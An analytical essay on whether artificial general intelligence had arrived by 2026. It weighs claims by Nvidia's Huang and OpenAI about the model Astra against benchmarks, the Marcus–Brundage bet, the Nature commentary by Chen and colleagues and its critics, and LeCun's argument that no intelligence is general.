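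The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X three days after the release. It was his second such announcement of the year. Kahn (2026) covered the first, in March, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Huang pointed then to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia had made the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't make his claim false.

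It is also unclear what either man was claiming. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. According to The Next Web, Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter. But the article describes that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while the charter refers to autonomy and economically valuable work.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, such as the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid for. Astra's results were very good but uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath (a set of mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's imitation game, the society had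 to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

The society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. If one model is good at mathematics and another at learning games, neither has shown that it can do both. Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had turned it into a form a computer could check.

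Astra had just beaten ARC Prize's human baseline, which was the best evidence for calling it AGI, but ARC Prize still declined to do so. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unfamiliar grid games are only a small sample of such skills. The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the games measure fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, and that there will probably never be a single test of something general.

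### Ten tasks and a bet

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus's standard was a list of tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that some of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults and others would challenge the most gifted people alive.

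| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot of a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of code without bugs |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; put published proofs into a form a computer can check |

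If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Ten separate systems don't count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. The judges may assume about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

A system that could do all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the last four to reach the threshold of eight, and very few people could do even one of those. This threshold is reasonable for the purpose Marcus and Brundage give the list. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't say that seven would show a lack of it. Forrester complains that Marcus has since treated the tasks as requirements for AGI. If they were requirements, almost no human would count as having general intelligence.

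In a post quoted in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote at Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He was still waiting to see what Astra could do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that it can learn new video games, though those games are small and don't require quick reactions. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, for which the suggested standard is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

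### The Nature commentary

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, four academics at the University of California San Diego concluded that AI was already at human level. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the case in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his co-authors think we should judge machines the same way.

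Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the commentary's three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors judged that language models had reached the first two levels, and they don't require the third because hardly any people reach it.

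They reject two of the arguments that these abilities are necessary. They answer the objection that models learn slowly by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. They also argue that models don't need to form their own goals to be intelligent, because the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent without ever starting a conversation if it had really answered every question correctly.

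The chess example shows that slow learning doesn't make a player worse at chess, but Chollet would ask whether someone who needs ten years to learn each new game is as intelligent as someone who needs one. The oracle is a better example, though a commenter on Daily Nous points out that the reply accompanying it is confusing. Chen and his co-authors say that autonomy is not constitutive of intelligence, while many critics say only that it is necessary. Something can be necessary to a thing without being part of it, as a ladder can be for reaching a shelf.

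The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, also on Daily Nous, that behaviour can't define intelligence. A table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He is right about the definition, but the objection does little to weaken behaviour as evidence of intelligence. With 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a real machine that converses well must be doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin replies that language models are unintelligent and produce good answers without being so large, but whether they are unintelligent is the question at issue.

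In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the commentary's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of what it does. But functionalists don't have to accept Maudlin's table, because they usually care about how a system's internal states work together as well as its output.

In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain the behaviour of language models by the fact that they predict tokens. On this view, a machine would count as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since a complete account of its mechanism would explain everything it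 did. People would also stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a stronger case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that good benchmark results aren't enough to show general intelligence, because developers train for the tests and the same behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons once learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they hadn't seen before, but this didn't show that pigeons could reason flexibly. In another experiment, language models often rated news sources as people did, but when the evidence was thin, people often withheld judgement while the models gave confident answers.

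The difference in confidence is a difference in behaviour, so it is a reason to improve behavioural tests rather than abandon them. Parts of the reply are also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models struggle with long tasks and that their mathematical results come mostly from recombining existing techniques on sometimes obscure problems. Models can now finish tasks that take people a working week, and the Navier–Stokes problem was well known. The reply's objection that models lack lasting goals of their own has held up better.

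*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, objects mainly to the question itself. If human-level intelligence is a mix of interrelated abilities, the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

### LeCun on generality and physical skill

LeCun argues that no intelligence is general, including ours. In a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, he imagined cutting a child's optic nerve and reconnecting its million or so fibres in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but he thinks the child would never learn to see well, because our visual system depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^(1,000,000) possible signals, and the number of ways to sort those signals into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these ways of sorting them.

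This shows that people can't learn everything, which few who call human intelligence general would deny. But it is a problem for the necessity argument, because if nobody is strictly general, a machine's failure to be general can't put it below people. A critic has to name the tasks that people do better. LeCun's own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, starts from such tasks.

The tasks he usually names are physical. In his 2024 interview with Fridman, he said that language models could pass the bar exam, but that no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours as a teenager can, or clear a dinner table without practice as a ten-year-old can. The *Nature* commentary answers this sort of objection with the example of Stephen Hawking, who could barely move but was plainly intelligent. Another commenter on Daily Nous finds that answer inconsistent, because the commentary defines AGI by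 the cognitive tasks humans can do and then calls it bias to include the ones that involve moving.

Hawking is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires working hands, but he doesn't answer LeCun's argument, which is more about how people understand and predict the physical world. Hawking did that very well. The driving comparison depends on how one counts prior experience, because a teenager who learns in 20 hours has already spent 16 years or more watching things move. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet so that it wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

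### Moving the goalposts

People who think that AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Musser writes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, including the first programs to beat people at chess. Forrester accuses Marcus of this, saying that several of Marcus's tasks describe superintelligence. But Marcus and Brundage wrote their list 20 months before Astra, using proposals Marcus had made in 2023 and 2024. ARC Prize had also already said in March, when models were scoring below 1%, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

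Changing a standard after a machine meets it can also be reasonable. Deep Blue could only play chess, so researchers were right to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. A critic who changes the standard has a weaker case if they don't explain what the old one missed, or if the new one would exclude most people.

People can also lower the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse their opponents of lowering it from robust competence in unfamiliar situations to good benchmark scores or paid work. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early researcher in the field, says that a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do after reading far less. Legg and Hutter's definition might support Agüera y Arcas's view, while Chollet's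 might support Bach's. Both definitions are older than the models in dispute.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has an explanation that doesn't involve bad faith, which is that definitions of AGI diverge as the target gets near. People driving from Edinburgh to London can share a car for hours before it matters that some want to go to Heathrow and others to Greenwich. Similarly, when no machine could hold a conversation, it didn't matter whether AGI meant doing most paid work, learning any skill as efficiently as a person or having every human mental ability, because machines were nowhere near any of them. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would agree was AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all."
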